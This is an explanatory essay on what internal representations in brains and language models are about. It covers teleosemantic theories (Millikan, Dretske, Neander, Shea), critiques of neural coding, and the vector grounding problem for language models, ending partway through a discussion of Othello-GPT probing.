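# What AI Systems' Internal Representations Are About, and Whom They Are For

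## What does it mean for an internal state to be about something, and for whom?

A representation is a thing or state that is about something else. A road map is about roads, and the sentence "it is raining in Oslo" is about the weather in Oslo. Most cognitive scientists hold that brains also contain representations, which are patterns of nerve-cell activity that stand for things such as the position of an obstacle and guide what the animal does next. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the same word for the numbers that an artificial neural network computes between its input and output. They can often work out from these numbers which city a text mentions, or where the pieces are in a board game whose moves the text lists.

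A researcher can learn something from a network's internal state even if the network doesn't use that information, or doesn't use the state at all. So we need to ask both what a state is about and for whom.

### Inside a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The program converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have several thousand entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from the old ones using stored numbers called weights, and part of each layer mixes vectors from different positions in the text. The vector for "bank" can therefore differ depending on whether the word follows "river" or "loan". The program uses the last vector in the sequence to compute a probability for every token on the list. After "The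 capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get a probability of 0.9, and thousands of others might each get a very small one. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs again.

The weights begin as random numbers. In pre-training, the model processes a very large body of existing text and predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a p of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a p of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. After each batch of text, a learning algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Post-training adjusts them further, with rewards for answers that people judge good or that a program can check as correct. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack,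 2020) describes neural networks in general in the same terms: an architecture, an objective function that measures success at the task, and a learning rule that changes the network to improve its score. Engineers do not assign meanings to the vectors in the middle layers at any stage.

Researchers use four basic terms when they study what information those vectors carry. Activations are the numbers a network computes at one layer for one input. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers treat as one unit of representation. A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from the activations. An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations, made to see how the output changes.

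The simplest probe computes a score w·h + b from an activation vector h. Suppose researchers collect activations for thousands of sentences that mention a city, label each sentence by whether the city is in France, and fit w and b to the labels. If the probe then sorts new sentences correctly, h carries that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. To test whether the rest of the network depends on it, researchers can shift h along the direction w, run the later layers, and compare the output with the original.

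### Vehicle, content and error

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the physical or computational state that does the representing, from its content, which is what the representation is about. The content determines what would make the representation accurate. The ink of a printed "Paris is in France" and the sound of someone saying those words are different vehicles with the same content. In a language model, the vehicles are patterns of activations. The dispute is over their content rather than their existence, since anyone with access to the model can print them out.

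A state that is about something can misrepresent it, as a map does when it shows a bridge where there is none. A theory of content has to allow for such errors, and correlation alone does not. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous, and Landau and Keren (2026) retell it for machine-learning researchers in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever its owner looks at a dog, and one dark evening a horse triggers it. We would naturally say that the state misrepresented the horse as a dog. But if a state is about whatever it correlates with, this one was about "a dog, or a horse in bad light" all along, and no mistake occurred. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Correlation also can't explain why the state is about the dog rather than the pattern of light the dog reflects or the image on the retina, since the state correlates equally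 well with all three.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows the same gap. A person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image reaches left for an object on the right and misses it. The flip destroys no information, because the states of the person's visual system still depend on the object's position as reliably as anyone else's. A measure of information would therefore not detect the error.

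### The forester and the tree

A forester can estimate the age of a felled tree from a seasonal climate by counting the rings in its trunk. The rings carry this information reliably, and the forester's estimate can be right or wrong. The tree doesn't use this information. The wood in the rings holds the tree up and some of it conducts water, but no process in the tree depends on the number of rings.

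In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools, and at a certain bend it closes a circuit that turns on the heating. Someone who knew the strip well could read the temperature from it, much as the forester reads the rings. But in the thermostat, a later step also depends on the bend, and the device keeps the room warm because the bend varies with the temperature.

What the forester learns from the tree rings is observer-relative content, which is what an outside investigator can infer from a state, whether or not the system uses it. Subject-relative content is what a state is about given its role in the system's own functioning. The thermostat's strip may have content of this kind. Baker and colleagues explain the distinction with examples like the tree rings. Heart rate carries information about excitement, and green leaves carry information about past sunlight,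 but people who say that a brain represents the world usually mean something richer.

One vehicle can have content of both kinds, and the two can differ. In an example from Baker and colleagues, electrical activity recorded from the scalp may have some cognitive content for the person whose brain produces it, while a security system uses the recording as a signature to identify that person. Similarly, a probe might use a model's activations to identify the decade when a text was written. Later layers may use information about the decade to choose period vocabulary, or the decade may be recoverable only because the text's words reveal it, with no later layer depending on it. The probe could be equally accurate in both cases.

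### Is a neural code a code for the experimenter?

Neuroscientists have argued over a version of this problem for some years. They often say that a neuron "encodes" a feature of the world. Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, argued that this language is often misleading and cannot be a sound basis for theories of how the brain works.

Some neurons in the visual cortex fire faster for edges of a certain tilt. An experimenter can show an animal bars at many tilts, record one such neuron's firing rate for each, and draw a tuning curve, which the experimenter can then use to infer a likely tilt from a firing rate. But the curve comes from the experimental protocol. Brette, in *Rate vs. timing (XIV) The neural “code”*, concludes that "codes for tilt" has no more empirical content here than "varies with tilt". The inference also depends on details that the firing rate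 does not convey. For example, the bar's contrast also changes the rate, and the experimenter can ignore this only because the experiment held contrast steady. Brette's *What is computational neuroscience?* makes the general point that a lawful relation between a stimulus X and an activity Y informs only an observer who can see both and knows how they correspond. If some other cause X′ had produced the same Y, the organism could not tell from Y alone.

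There is also a threat of regress. A code needs a reader who already knows what the code words stand for. If the brain contains such a reader, then the reader's knowledge is just what the theory was supposed to explain. In his response to the commentaries on his article, Brette (2019), in *Neural coding*, says that the "neural code" belongs to the experimenter's Umwelt and not to the organism's. (Umwelt is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as an organism can detect it and act on it.)

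Several commentators thought the problem could be fixed. De Wit and colleagues agreed that neuroscientists too often report what an experimenter can decode from neural activity, and proposed that they ask what the brain can decode instead. Brette rejected this because he thought it kept the observer's point of view and only moved the observer into the brain. To decode literally means to turn a signal back into the original message, and the brain does not turn its own activity back into degrees of tilt.

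Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, dispute another of Brette's claims, that only the whole organism has functions and its parts do not. They reply that biologists assign functions to parts all the time. The heart circulates blood and the kidneys clean it, even if the goals these functions serve are the organism's. Researchers can likewise define encoding and decoding by the variables that matter for the organism's fitness. This is a good answer on functions, but Barack and Jaegle say they leave aside Brette's case against representation.

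The better reply to the regress comes from Baker and colleagues, who define the user of a representation as just the process or entity that the state feeds into and that performs the task in question. The user may be the whole animal, a later stage of processing or even a scientist. On this account, a user inside the system doesn't need a tuning curve or any knowledge of the stimulus, just as the switch in the thermostat doesn't need to know the temperature. It only has to respond to the state in a way that suits what the state correlates with. Experiments can show that such users exist. For example, intervening on MT, a motion-sensitive area of a monkey's brain, changes the monkey's judgement of which way a field of dots is moving.

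This seems to me enough to stop the regress, but it doesn't fully answer Brette's objection. When a later process responds to a state, that shows the system uses the state, but not which of the many things correlated with the state is its content. Brette still calls representation an important concept, and objects to identifying representations with codes.

### One word in three disciplines

Some of this disagreement comes from different uses of the word "representation". Baker and colleagues, who include philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguish three uses. A representation may be a state that carries information, a state whose information the system could use, or a state that the system does use.

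In the first use, which is common in machine learning, an internal state r represents x if r depends statistically on x, so any non-constant function of the input counts as a representation. Landau and Keren don't object to this use as engineering vocabulary. It lets researchers compare and improve internal states without first settling a philosophical question. But under this definition, a state cannot misrepresent anything, and it represents everything it depends on.

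Machine-learning researchers also care about format, which leads to the second use. Poldrack gives the example of a photograph of his cat, stored as a grid of about 1.5 million grey values. It is easy to compute the average brightness from the grid but very hard to compute whether it shows a cat, even though the grid contains all the information needed. Later layers of a network cannot add to this information. If a layer applies a computation f to a representation r of an input x, then I(x; f(r)) ≤ I(x; r), where I measures how much information one variable carries about another. But layers can rearrange the information until a simple decoder can extract it. Whether information is usable therefore always depends on the decoder. Baker and colleagues note that a retina could count as representing objects for its owner, who has the rest of a visual system to process its output, but not for an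 eavesdropper with less computing power, much as an encrypted file has readable contents only for someone with the key.

According to Poldrack, neuroscientists generally use "representation" to mean a systematic relation between neural activity and features of the world. The standard example is the place cell, a neuron in the hippocampus that fires most when the animal is in one particular location. In practice, neuroscientists count only some of these relations as representation, and they seldom say why. *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* points out that place-cell activity also correlates with the direction in which the animal is about to turn, yet the usual explanations of navigation treat the cells as representing places.

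Philosophers have mostly asked what makes an internal state about something. Many hold that the system must use the state, and that the state's normal downstream effects matter to its content at least as much as its causes do. Some add that a history of selection must explain why the state has those effects. Poldrack thinks that the states of brains and artificial networks already qualify as representations. His cat photograph is one of 256 to the power 1,542,984 possible images of its size, so no system could store a separate response to each. He concludes that a system that behaves intelligently must have internal states that reflect the structure of the world. This argument makes it likely that such states exist somewhere in a capable network, but it does not show which states they are or what any one of them is about. Landau and Keren ask researchers to identify the states that carry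 content, show how they contribute to success and failure at a task, and trace their causal role inside the model.

Individual scientists do not always stick to one meaning either. At a 2024 conference on computational neuroscience, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which sense they had in mind when thinking about representations and which they relied on in print. Some thought in terms of use but published in terms of usability, and others thought in terms of usability but published in terms of information. No one did the reverse. The poll was informal, but its results fit the fact that experiments can establish a correlation much more easily than a use.

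### Three readings of "for the system"

"For the system" is ambiguous too. It can mean that the system uses the state, in that a later process depends on the state and helps produce the system's behavior. It can mean that the content is framed from the system's position, in terms of differences the system can detect or respond to. Or it can mean that what the state is about matters to the system, so that things go better or worse for it depending on whether the state is accurate.

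What a state represents from an animal's position can differ from what matters to the animal, as it does in the frog. Cells in a part of the frog's brain called the optic tectum respond to small, dark, moving spots, and their activity leads the frog to snap. Baker and colleagues report that researchers have known this for decades and still disagree on whether the content is "frog food" or "small moving object". The frog clearly uses the state, since it drives the snap. If the content has to be framed from the frog's position, "small moving object" is the better description, because a cardboard cut-out that moves like a worm may set off the same response. But food is what matters to the frog, which will starve if it snaps at cardboard often enough.

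For a language model, use is the easiest of the three to investigate, because researchers can read and change every activation. The frame is harder to investigate, because a probe label such as "located in France" comes from a person's knowledge of geography, and the model may draw a different distinction. Whether anything matters to a language model is less clear still. Engineers want to lower the loss, and a high loss is bad for their purposes, but it takes a further argument to show that it is bad for the model. Brette insists that any explanation of organisms has to say how they manage to behave appropriately or to live at all, and he looks for the standard of appropriate behaviour in the organism's own organisation, not in an outside reference.

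A state can have content even if the system that contains it has no understanding or consciousness. Patients with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet unconscious visual states still shape what they do. Baker and colleagues think it plausible that a system could have representations in all three of their senses of the term without having a mind, beliefs or genuine understanding. They note that many researchers who deny that language models understand language accept that the models may well represent it. A successful probe, even when backed by a successful intervention, is therefore evidence about what a model computes with, and we need separate evidence to tell whether the model understands or experiences anything.

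## How can a biological function fix what a state represents?

A frog snapping at a passing speck uses some state of its visual system, but that use alone doesn't settle whether the state represents flies, food or small moving things. Teleosemantics is a family of theories that try to settle such questions by claiming that what a state represents depends on its function, or on the function of the mechanism that makes or uses it. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau started the programme in the mid-1980s. Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, describes its aim as showing how the internal states of a purely physical agent could represent the world as a matter of objective fact. If the programme succeeds, what the frog's state represents doesn't depend on anyone studying the frog.

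### Why causes alone leave no room for error

On the simplest theory of content, a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls this the crude causal theory. It faces Fodor's disjunction problem, because anything that triggers the state by mistake becomes part of its content. The problem also arises without any error. If a friend's talk about a childhood dog reminds Scott of his childhood cat, then talk of dogs has caused Scott to think about a cat, but his thoughts aren't about talk of dogs.

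One repair is to count only the causes that operate when conditions are good. The theorist then has to say what makes conditions good, and defining them as conditions in which only cats cause the state would assume the answer. A teleological theorist can say that conditions are good when they allow the perceptual system to do what it is for. This answer relies on the idea of what a system is for, which biologists use all the time.

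### Selected functions

The selected function of a trait is the past effect that explains why evolution, learning or training kept it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce, so only the pumping explains why animals have hearts today. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and the noise is a side effect.

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) gives a rough definition of a proper function, which an item can have in two ways. An item has the proper function of doing F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F and it exists because they did F. It also has that proper function if it comes from a device that has the function of doing F and normally does F by making such items. Millikan calls the second kind a derived proper function.

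The appeal to history allows for malfunction. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, and a can opener that won't open any can is still for opening cans. The philosopher Robert Cummins defined a part's function as what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system. On that account, a part that can't pump can't have the function of pumping. Millikan adds that clouds arguably have a function on Cummins's account, because they make rain within the water cycle, though clouds have no purpose. If a state can have the function of representing, it can also fail to represent, which makes error possible. This standard is descriptive, because saying that a heart is supposed to pump reports which effect of earlier hearts explains why hearts still exist, and implies nothing about what anyone ought to do.

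A trait can also lose its function. Penguins' flippers descend from forelimbs that selection once favoured for flight, but flying is no longer their function, so several philosophers tie function to recent selection. Functions can also come from processes other than natural selection among organisms. Theorists of content have proposed conditioning, the spread of cultural habits and selection among neural connections, and the training of an artificial network is another obvious candidate.

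### Millikan: what the consumer needs

For Millikan, a representation is a message from a producer to a consumer, and evolution or learning has fitted the two to each other. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and the beavers nearby dive. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of monkeys that run into the trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. These responses would help them survive if a leopard, an eagle or a snake, respectively, were nearby. Papineau concludes that a call is true when responding to it as the monkeys do would help them survive, so the hearers' behavior determines what the caller's signal means.

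Producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. In the frog, the visual system produces a signal, and the motor mechanisms that dart out the tongue consume it. To find the signal's content, Millikan first identifies what the consumer did in the past that led to its preservation, which was to feed frogs. She then asks what the signal had to correspond to for the tongue to bring in a meal. There had to be food where the frog snapped, so the signal's content is that there is food here now. "Fly" would be too narrow, since any other nutritious insect would also have fed the frog, and "small, dark, moving thing" would be too broad, since it includes specks of dirt, which don't feed frogs.

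An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from correlation. Suppose 20% of a frog's snaps hit flies, and the frog gains 10 units of energy from each. The other 80% hit drifting specks, and the frog loses 1 unit on each. The average gain per snap is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. A frog that never snapped would gain 0, so selection can keep a signal that is wrong four times out of five. More generally, if the frog gains b from each hit and loses c on each miss, snapping gains energy on average whenever the proportion of hits, p, is greater than c/(b + c). Here that threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

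Specks cause most of the snaps in this pond, but the flies, not the specks, explain why frogs still have the signal. Without flies, a frog would lose 1 unit on every snap, and without specks it would gain 10. The flies explain the signal's persistence because they are food, since equally nutritious moths would give the same gains and losses.

Past frogs needed oxygen and gravity as well as food, but the signal presumably doesn't mean "food, oxygen and gravity". Several of Millikan's readers answer that only conditions specific to the signal belong in its content, and oxygen is there whether or not the signal occurs. A harder case is a fly that carries an infection or has a hungry crow beside it. Snapping at such flies did past frogs no good, so the content might have to be "uninfected food with no crow nearby". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan replies that the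 frog's visual system could have the function of producing such a specific signal only if something reaching the eye carried information about infections and crows, and nothing does. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on what the producer can detect, whereas in Millikan's earlier work content depended almost entirely on the consumer.

### Dretske: recruited because of what it indicates

Fred Dretske started from the information a state carries. On his account, a state indicates a condition only if, given certain background circumstances, the condition is certain to hold when the state occurs. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, as long as nothing else rings doorbells. If squirrels started setting doorbells off, the ringing would no longer indicate a visitor. Because a state can't indicate a condition that doesn't hold, indication alone can't explain misrepresentation.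 Dretske therefore identified a state's content with what it has the function of indicating. A state acquires this function when some process, typically learning, recruits it as a cause of movement because of what it indicates. For example, an animal might learn to approach when a certain internal state occurs because that state has occurred when food was present. If the state later occurs without food, it misrepresents food as present.

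Our frog fits this account badly. The probability of a fly, given the signal, was only 0.2, so the signal never indicated flies and no process could have recruited it to indicate them. Strictly applied, Dretske's definition makes the signal about something small, dark and moving, which it did indicate reliably. Fodor objected more generally that Dretske requires perfect reliability during recruitment and allows mistakes only afterwards. Dretske could reply that the right background circumstances exclude drifting specks, but it is hard to list those circumstances without choosing them to get the desired answer.

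Dretske worried about a different problem, which he illustrated with marine bacteria that can't tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above the bacteria, they swim up and die. This looks like what Dretske called "nature's way of making a mistake", but if the magnets' function is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they performed it and misrepresented nothing. Selection for finding low oxygen was also selection for following the field, because the bacteria found low oxygen by following the field. Human vision raises the same difficulty, since the function of a visual state could be to indicate a dog or only the light the dog reflects.

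In 1986, Dretske argued that determinate content requires an animal that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. If it can learn to recognize food by sight, smell or sound, and then by further signs, no fixed list of stimuli covers everything that triggers the state, and food is what the triggers have in common. Barry Loewer pointed out that learning stops at death, so every animal's triggers can eventually be listed in full. The proposal also seems to rule out error in innate perception. Dretske later dropped learning as a general condition on content, but kept it for contents that explain behavior. On this later view, if a frog's snap is innate, the frog's internal signal might still have content, but that content wouldn't explain why the frog snaps.

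### Neander: what the producer responds to

Karen Neander also based content on a system's inputs, but without Dretske's demand for certainty. Millikan and Papineau had argued that functions are effects, so a theory based on functions can't appeal to what causes a representation. Neander replied that responding is itself something a mechanism does. A visual system can have the function of going into a certain state in response to red if selection favoured it partly because it was disposed to do so. The state then represents the feature the system has the function of responding to.

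On Neander's account, the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving. The frog's visual system responds to how things look, not to whether they contain nutrients. Selection can favour only dispositions that some ancestor had, and no ancestral frog had eyes that were sensitive to nutrition. Selection favoured the response because small, dark, moving things were often edible, but on this account that fact isn't part of what the state represents.

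Neander used the asymmetry between means and ends to explain why the state is about the object and not the light coming from it. The system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way around. A state represents the end rather than the means, as long as the system can respond to that end at all.

Millikan and Neander therefore disagree about how often the frog is wrong. In the pond with specks, 80% of its signals are false on Millikan's theory, but all of them may be true on Neander's. The frog can still make mistakes on Neander's theory, for example by producing the signal in response to something large and looming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions frogs with damage to the thalamus, a relay area in the brain, which try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs.

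A story by Paul Pietroski favours Neander. Creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state triggered by red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise. The climbers survive because this keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the brain state is about the absence of snorf. Pietroski thinks it is plainly about red. If someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would run towards them, and they might not recognise a snorf when they saw one. Millikan accepts the consequence and answers that what a state represents can differ from what causes it. A tortoise, for example, may represent something as food although nutritional value is invisible. Neander's theory better explains how the kimu would respond to the flag, while Millikan's connects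 the content to the benefit that kept the behaviour going.

### Shea: what explains success at a task

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea says that a system has a task when it reliably brings about some outcome and a process has stabilised this behaviour. The process may be evolution, learning from feedback, or persistence, in which the outcome helps an individual survive and so keep producing it. Some of the system's internal states stand in useful relations to the world. A state may correlate with a condition, for instance, or a set of states may match the structure of a place as a map does. Shea holds that the states represent the conditions involved in the relations that the system uses to perform its task.

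The frog's task, stabilised by evolution, is to get food into its stomach. The signal's correlation with food at a particular spot helps explain why frogs succeed. Its correlation with small, dark, moving things also helps explain this, but only because some of those things are food. Shea's approach, like Millikan's, therefore seems to favour food as what the signal represents. The correlation with food doesn't have to be strong. A signal followed by food 20% of the time is still useful if food turns up at only 1% of the places where there is no signal. Landau and Keren highlight Shea's theory because it allows learning and design to supply the functions, so a system with no evolutionary history can still have representations.

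### Does function leave the content undecided?

Fodor thought that functions couldn't determine which of the candidate contents the frog's state has. Suppose that in the frog's old habitat, every fly was a small, dark, moving thing and nothing else was. Whenever a frog snapped at a fly, it also snapped at a small, dark, moving thing, so its history of success is the same under both descriptions. If the content then depends on which description a theorist prefers, it is not a fact about the frog.

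The standard reply is that selection is a causal process. The heart's pumping and thumping always occurred together, but only the pumping caused hearts to spread. Two properties that always occur together can still have different effects, and so can play different roles in selection. Fodor pressed the objection with properties that necessarily occur together, such as having three angles and having three sides, for a closed figure with straight edges. A defender can reply that properties with exactly the same causal powers are one property, and that our two ways of thinking about it differ as representational vehicles or in the simpler concepts that make them up.

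But causal selection doesn't settle the case of the frog, because looking like prey and being nutritious both made a causal difference. Neander gives the parallel of a gene in antelopes that changed the shape of a blood protein. The change increased oxygen uptake, which let the antelopes live on higher ground, where they found richer grass and became healthier. Each effect helped the gene spread, and nothing in its history singles out one of them as the function. Likewise, the frog's detector responded to small dark things, which helped the frog catch them and get food. The problem remains even if many specks are inedible and many edible things don't move.

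Nicholas Agar combined the candidates and proposed "small, dark, moving food". Daniel Dennett and Papineau accepted that in an animal as simple as a frog there may be no fact about which content is correct. Papineau's reason is that frogs, unlike us, don't have separate beliefs and desires. This view is plausible for frogs, but it can't be the whole answer for people, whose thoughts about flies are clearly different from their thoughts about food. Millikan's and Neander's theories each give a fairly definite content, so the charge that functions leave content open does not refute either of them. But they give different contents for the same frog with the same history, and the choice between them depends partly on whether we want to explain how the frog processes what it sees or why frogs still snap. This is a real problem for a programme that set out to find objective facts about content.

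### Swampman

Donald Davidson imagined a chance collision of particles in a swamp that produces an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks home and talks to Davidson's friends, who notice no difference. Swampman has no ancestors, no past learning and no designer, so on the historical account his heart has no function and his brain states have no content. That would mean he has no beliefs, true or false, which many people find absurd.

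The example works only if the duplicate is an accident. If a machine had copied Davidson, the result would be a reproduction in Millikan's sense and could have the functions of the original. Millikan compares an accidental double of the reader to fool's gold. People who know what "gold" means can still mistake fool's gold for gold, and they would similarly mistake the double's heart for something with a purpose. On her view, a definition of function is like the chemist's definition of water, which describes what underlies the signs by which we recognise water. In the actual world, everything as intricately organised as a heart has the right kind of history, so inferring purpose from organisation fails only in cases that never occur.

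Dretske tried to weaken the intuition by imagining that a storm in a junkyard assembles an exact duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the part resembling a fuel gauge doesn't move with the amount of fuel. We are inclined to call that part a broken gauge, but it can't have failed to perform its function if nothing gave it one. On any view, Swampman also lacks some of Davidson's thoughts. He can't remember Davidson's childhood, because he wasn't there, and he can't correctly think that he is going home to his wife, because he has no wife.

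Consciousness makes the case harder. Many philosophers think that what a person feels at any moment depends only on their physical state at that moment. If so, Swampman has a sensation of red as soon as he looks at a tomato. It then seems to him that he sees something red, and this seeming appears to have content. Dretske avoided this conclusion by holding that consciousness itself depends on content, so Swampman has neither. Those who reject this view must say either that Swampman can have the sensation without anything seeming red to him, or that the seeming can't be true or false in the usual way.

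Shea's response is less drastic. Landau and Keren report that Shea agrees Swampman's states have no settled content when he first appears, but thinks they acquire content once he acts, gets feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. On this view, content still needs a history, but the history can be short.

### Contents that no ancestor had

If past selection fixes what a thought represents, it is hard to explain how we can think about democracy or quarks. No ancestor of ours survived because of an accurate thought about democracy. Quarks have affected everyone's ancestors all the time, in every environment, so selection could not favour responding to them in particular. New desires raise a similar problem. In Papineau's theory, the content of a desire is the effect for which past selection favoured that type of desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the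 counterexample of a desire to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars while wearing two carrots for horns, which probably no one has ever had. On Papineau's theory, the first person to want this would have a desire with no history of selection and therefore no content.

An obvious answer is to apply the theory only to simple concepts and let people combine them. CARROT and HORN would each have a history, and the strange desire would get its content from them, as a new sentence gets its meaning from familiar words. Papineau can accept this for some desires, but he has to explain why the belief that there is food in the fridge doesn't also get its content from its parts. Those who accept it for beliefs and desires in general have to explain how people build DEMOCRACY from simpler concepts, and philosophers have had great trouble defining almost any ordinary word in simpler terms.

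Millikan's answer relies on derived functions. An octopus has mechanisms whose function is to make its skin match its surroundings. When it settles on a piece of seabed unlike any its ancestors met, the pattern on its skin has the function of hiding it there. That pattern has no history of selection, but gets its function from the mechanism that produced it and the octopus's surroundings. Evolution may also have given us a mechanism for learning to recognise individual faces. After someone meets a woman named Anna, the mechanism produces a new state with the function of recognising Anna, although Anna played no part in human evolution. Derived functions also allow for error, because, as Millikan notes, a device working in abnormal conditions may produce items that can't perform their functions.

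This explains how a learning mechanism can produce new contents within a domain it already suits, such as faces or kinds of animal. It is much less clear which mechanism, with which function, would let us think about quarks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls sophisticated concepts the weightiest problem for teleosemantics and the hardest to assess, partly because there are many kinds and each version of the theory handles them differently. No other naturalistic theory has made clear how we think about quarks or democracy either.

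### Does teleosemantics assume what it should explain?

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that teleosemantics can't explain without circularity how a physical system that represents nothing could first come to have representations. Wu means a demanding kind of representation, in which a state must stand for something, later operations must be sensitive to what it stands for, and a mismatch must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not only in an observer's judgement.

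Wu objects to using teleosemantics to explain how representation originates. Many states vary with the environment, but on a teleosemantic theory a state is a representation only if other parts of the system use it as a guide in the right way. Wu thinks that a system that uses its states in this organised way is already representing, so explaining the origin of representation by such use would be like explaining the first replicator by appeal to replication. Wu accepts that natural selection doesn't presuppose representation, and doesn't object to teleosemantics as an account of which content an existing representation has.

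A defender can try to describe the origin in purely causal terms. Suppose a mutation in some ancestor of the frog connects a cell that responds to movement with the muscles of the tongue, so that the tongue shoots out whenever the cell fires. Some moving things are edible, so animals with the connection eat more and leave more offspring. Many generations later, the connection exists because the firing coincided with food often enough. At every stage, the muscles only had to respond to the firing, not to what it was about. On Millikan's theory, the signal is now about food, and this account of its origin doesn't mention content.

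Wu answers moves of this kind by saying that describing the physical arrangement doesn't yet explain why anything in it counts as a representation. A supporter of Millikan would reply that the history of selection explains this, so the two sides disagree about what representation is. The frog's signal may fail Wu's last condition, since nothing in the frog has to register a snap at a speck as a failure. People who think the signal represents food anyway can explain how representation began, but those who accept Wu's conditions still have to explain how animals got from signals like the frog's to states that meet them.

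Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin had earlier made a related complaint, that teleosemantics explains only a poorer relation between internal states and the world and lacks the tools to explain a richer one. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, find two requirements in this complaint: content must be able to be true or false, and it must be intensional, meaning that two contents can differ even when they concern the same thing. They point out that the objection works only if teleosemantics is subject to both. On Millikan's theory, the frog's signal meets the first requirement, because it is false when there is no food. Intensionality is harder to meet, because representing an insect as a fly would have to differ from representing the same insect as a meal, and nothing the frog does depends on such a difference.

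## What has training selected a language model's states to represent?

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how the symbols in a computer program could mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who interpret them. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated it in 1990 with a system that knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. The system can look up one string of characters and find others, and then look those up, but it only ever finds more strings of characters.

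*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) restates the problem for neural networks, which compute with vectors instead of symbols. In older AI programs, a programmer decided what each symbol stood for. Terry Winograd's 1968 program SHRDLU, for example, moved virtual blocks in response to typed commands, and its code tied the word "red" to a property of the blocks. A language model gets its vectors from training, which gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. But the vector for "coconut" can be close to the one for "palm" and far from the one for "invoice" without any of them being about anything outside the text.

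The word "grounding" has several meanings in this literature. A representation of dogs might be tied to a sensory image of a dog, to other words such as "pet", to an understanding that two speakers have reached in conversation, or to an entry in a database. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that all of these tie one representation to another, so the same question comes up again about the image or the database entry. They make this complaint about Harnad's own solution, which was to connect symbols to sensory representations. What a model needs is referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing in the world it is about. (Logical words such as "and" may be an exception, since their role in inference may be all there is to their meaning.)

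Teleosemantics supplies the conditions for referential grounding. According to the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), a system's internal states must have suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying this information. The system must also use the information, as the frog's tongue muscles use the signal from its eyes.

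### Information by way of testimony

A text-trained model has had no direct contact with dogs or cities, but the people who wrote its training text have. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the world has shaped what people write. This affects the facts they state, the categories they use, and even the order of their sentences, since stories usually tell events in the order they happened. Training on this text gives a model indirect causal connections to the things people write about.

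Much of what people know is just as indirect. Most of us have only heard or read about enriched uranium, yet our thoughts can still be about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat a language model as one more link in this chain of testimony. In their view, the model's dependence on people explains how its states came to be about uranium, but it doesn't follow that the states are about uranium only for someone who interprets them. In a later post for the Brains Blog, though, they call the model's complete dependence on such testimony a substantial difference from the biological case.

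Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, doubts that the chain carries enough information. People write about coconuts that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This would be a serious problem for a state supposed to mean "there is a coconut here", as the frog's state means "there is food here now". It matters less for general facts. If coconuts grew underground, people would write different things about them, and training would produce different vectors.

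### What does next-token prediction select for?

Tree rings carry information too, so most of the dispute is about what training has selected a model's states to represent. The pre-training loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and it doesn't depend on anything outside the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model's immediate function is to predict tokens. They ask whether it can have a further function that it performs by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately.

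They argue from efficiency that pre-training alone could give a model such a function. People can describe one state of affairs in an enormous number of ways, and a network needs far fewer parameters to track the state of affairs and work out the likely wordings than to memorise the descriptions. Predicting text well also amounts to compressing it well. An ideal code needs −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p, so a model with a lower loss can be used to compress the same text into a smaller file. If a structured part of the world produced the text, the most compact description of the text may capture that structure.

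Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 to predict moves from written records of the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. Nanda and colleagues then found directions in its activations that mark each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they edited the activations to flip a square between "mine" and "yours", the predictions changed to moves that suited the altered board.

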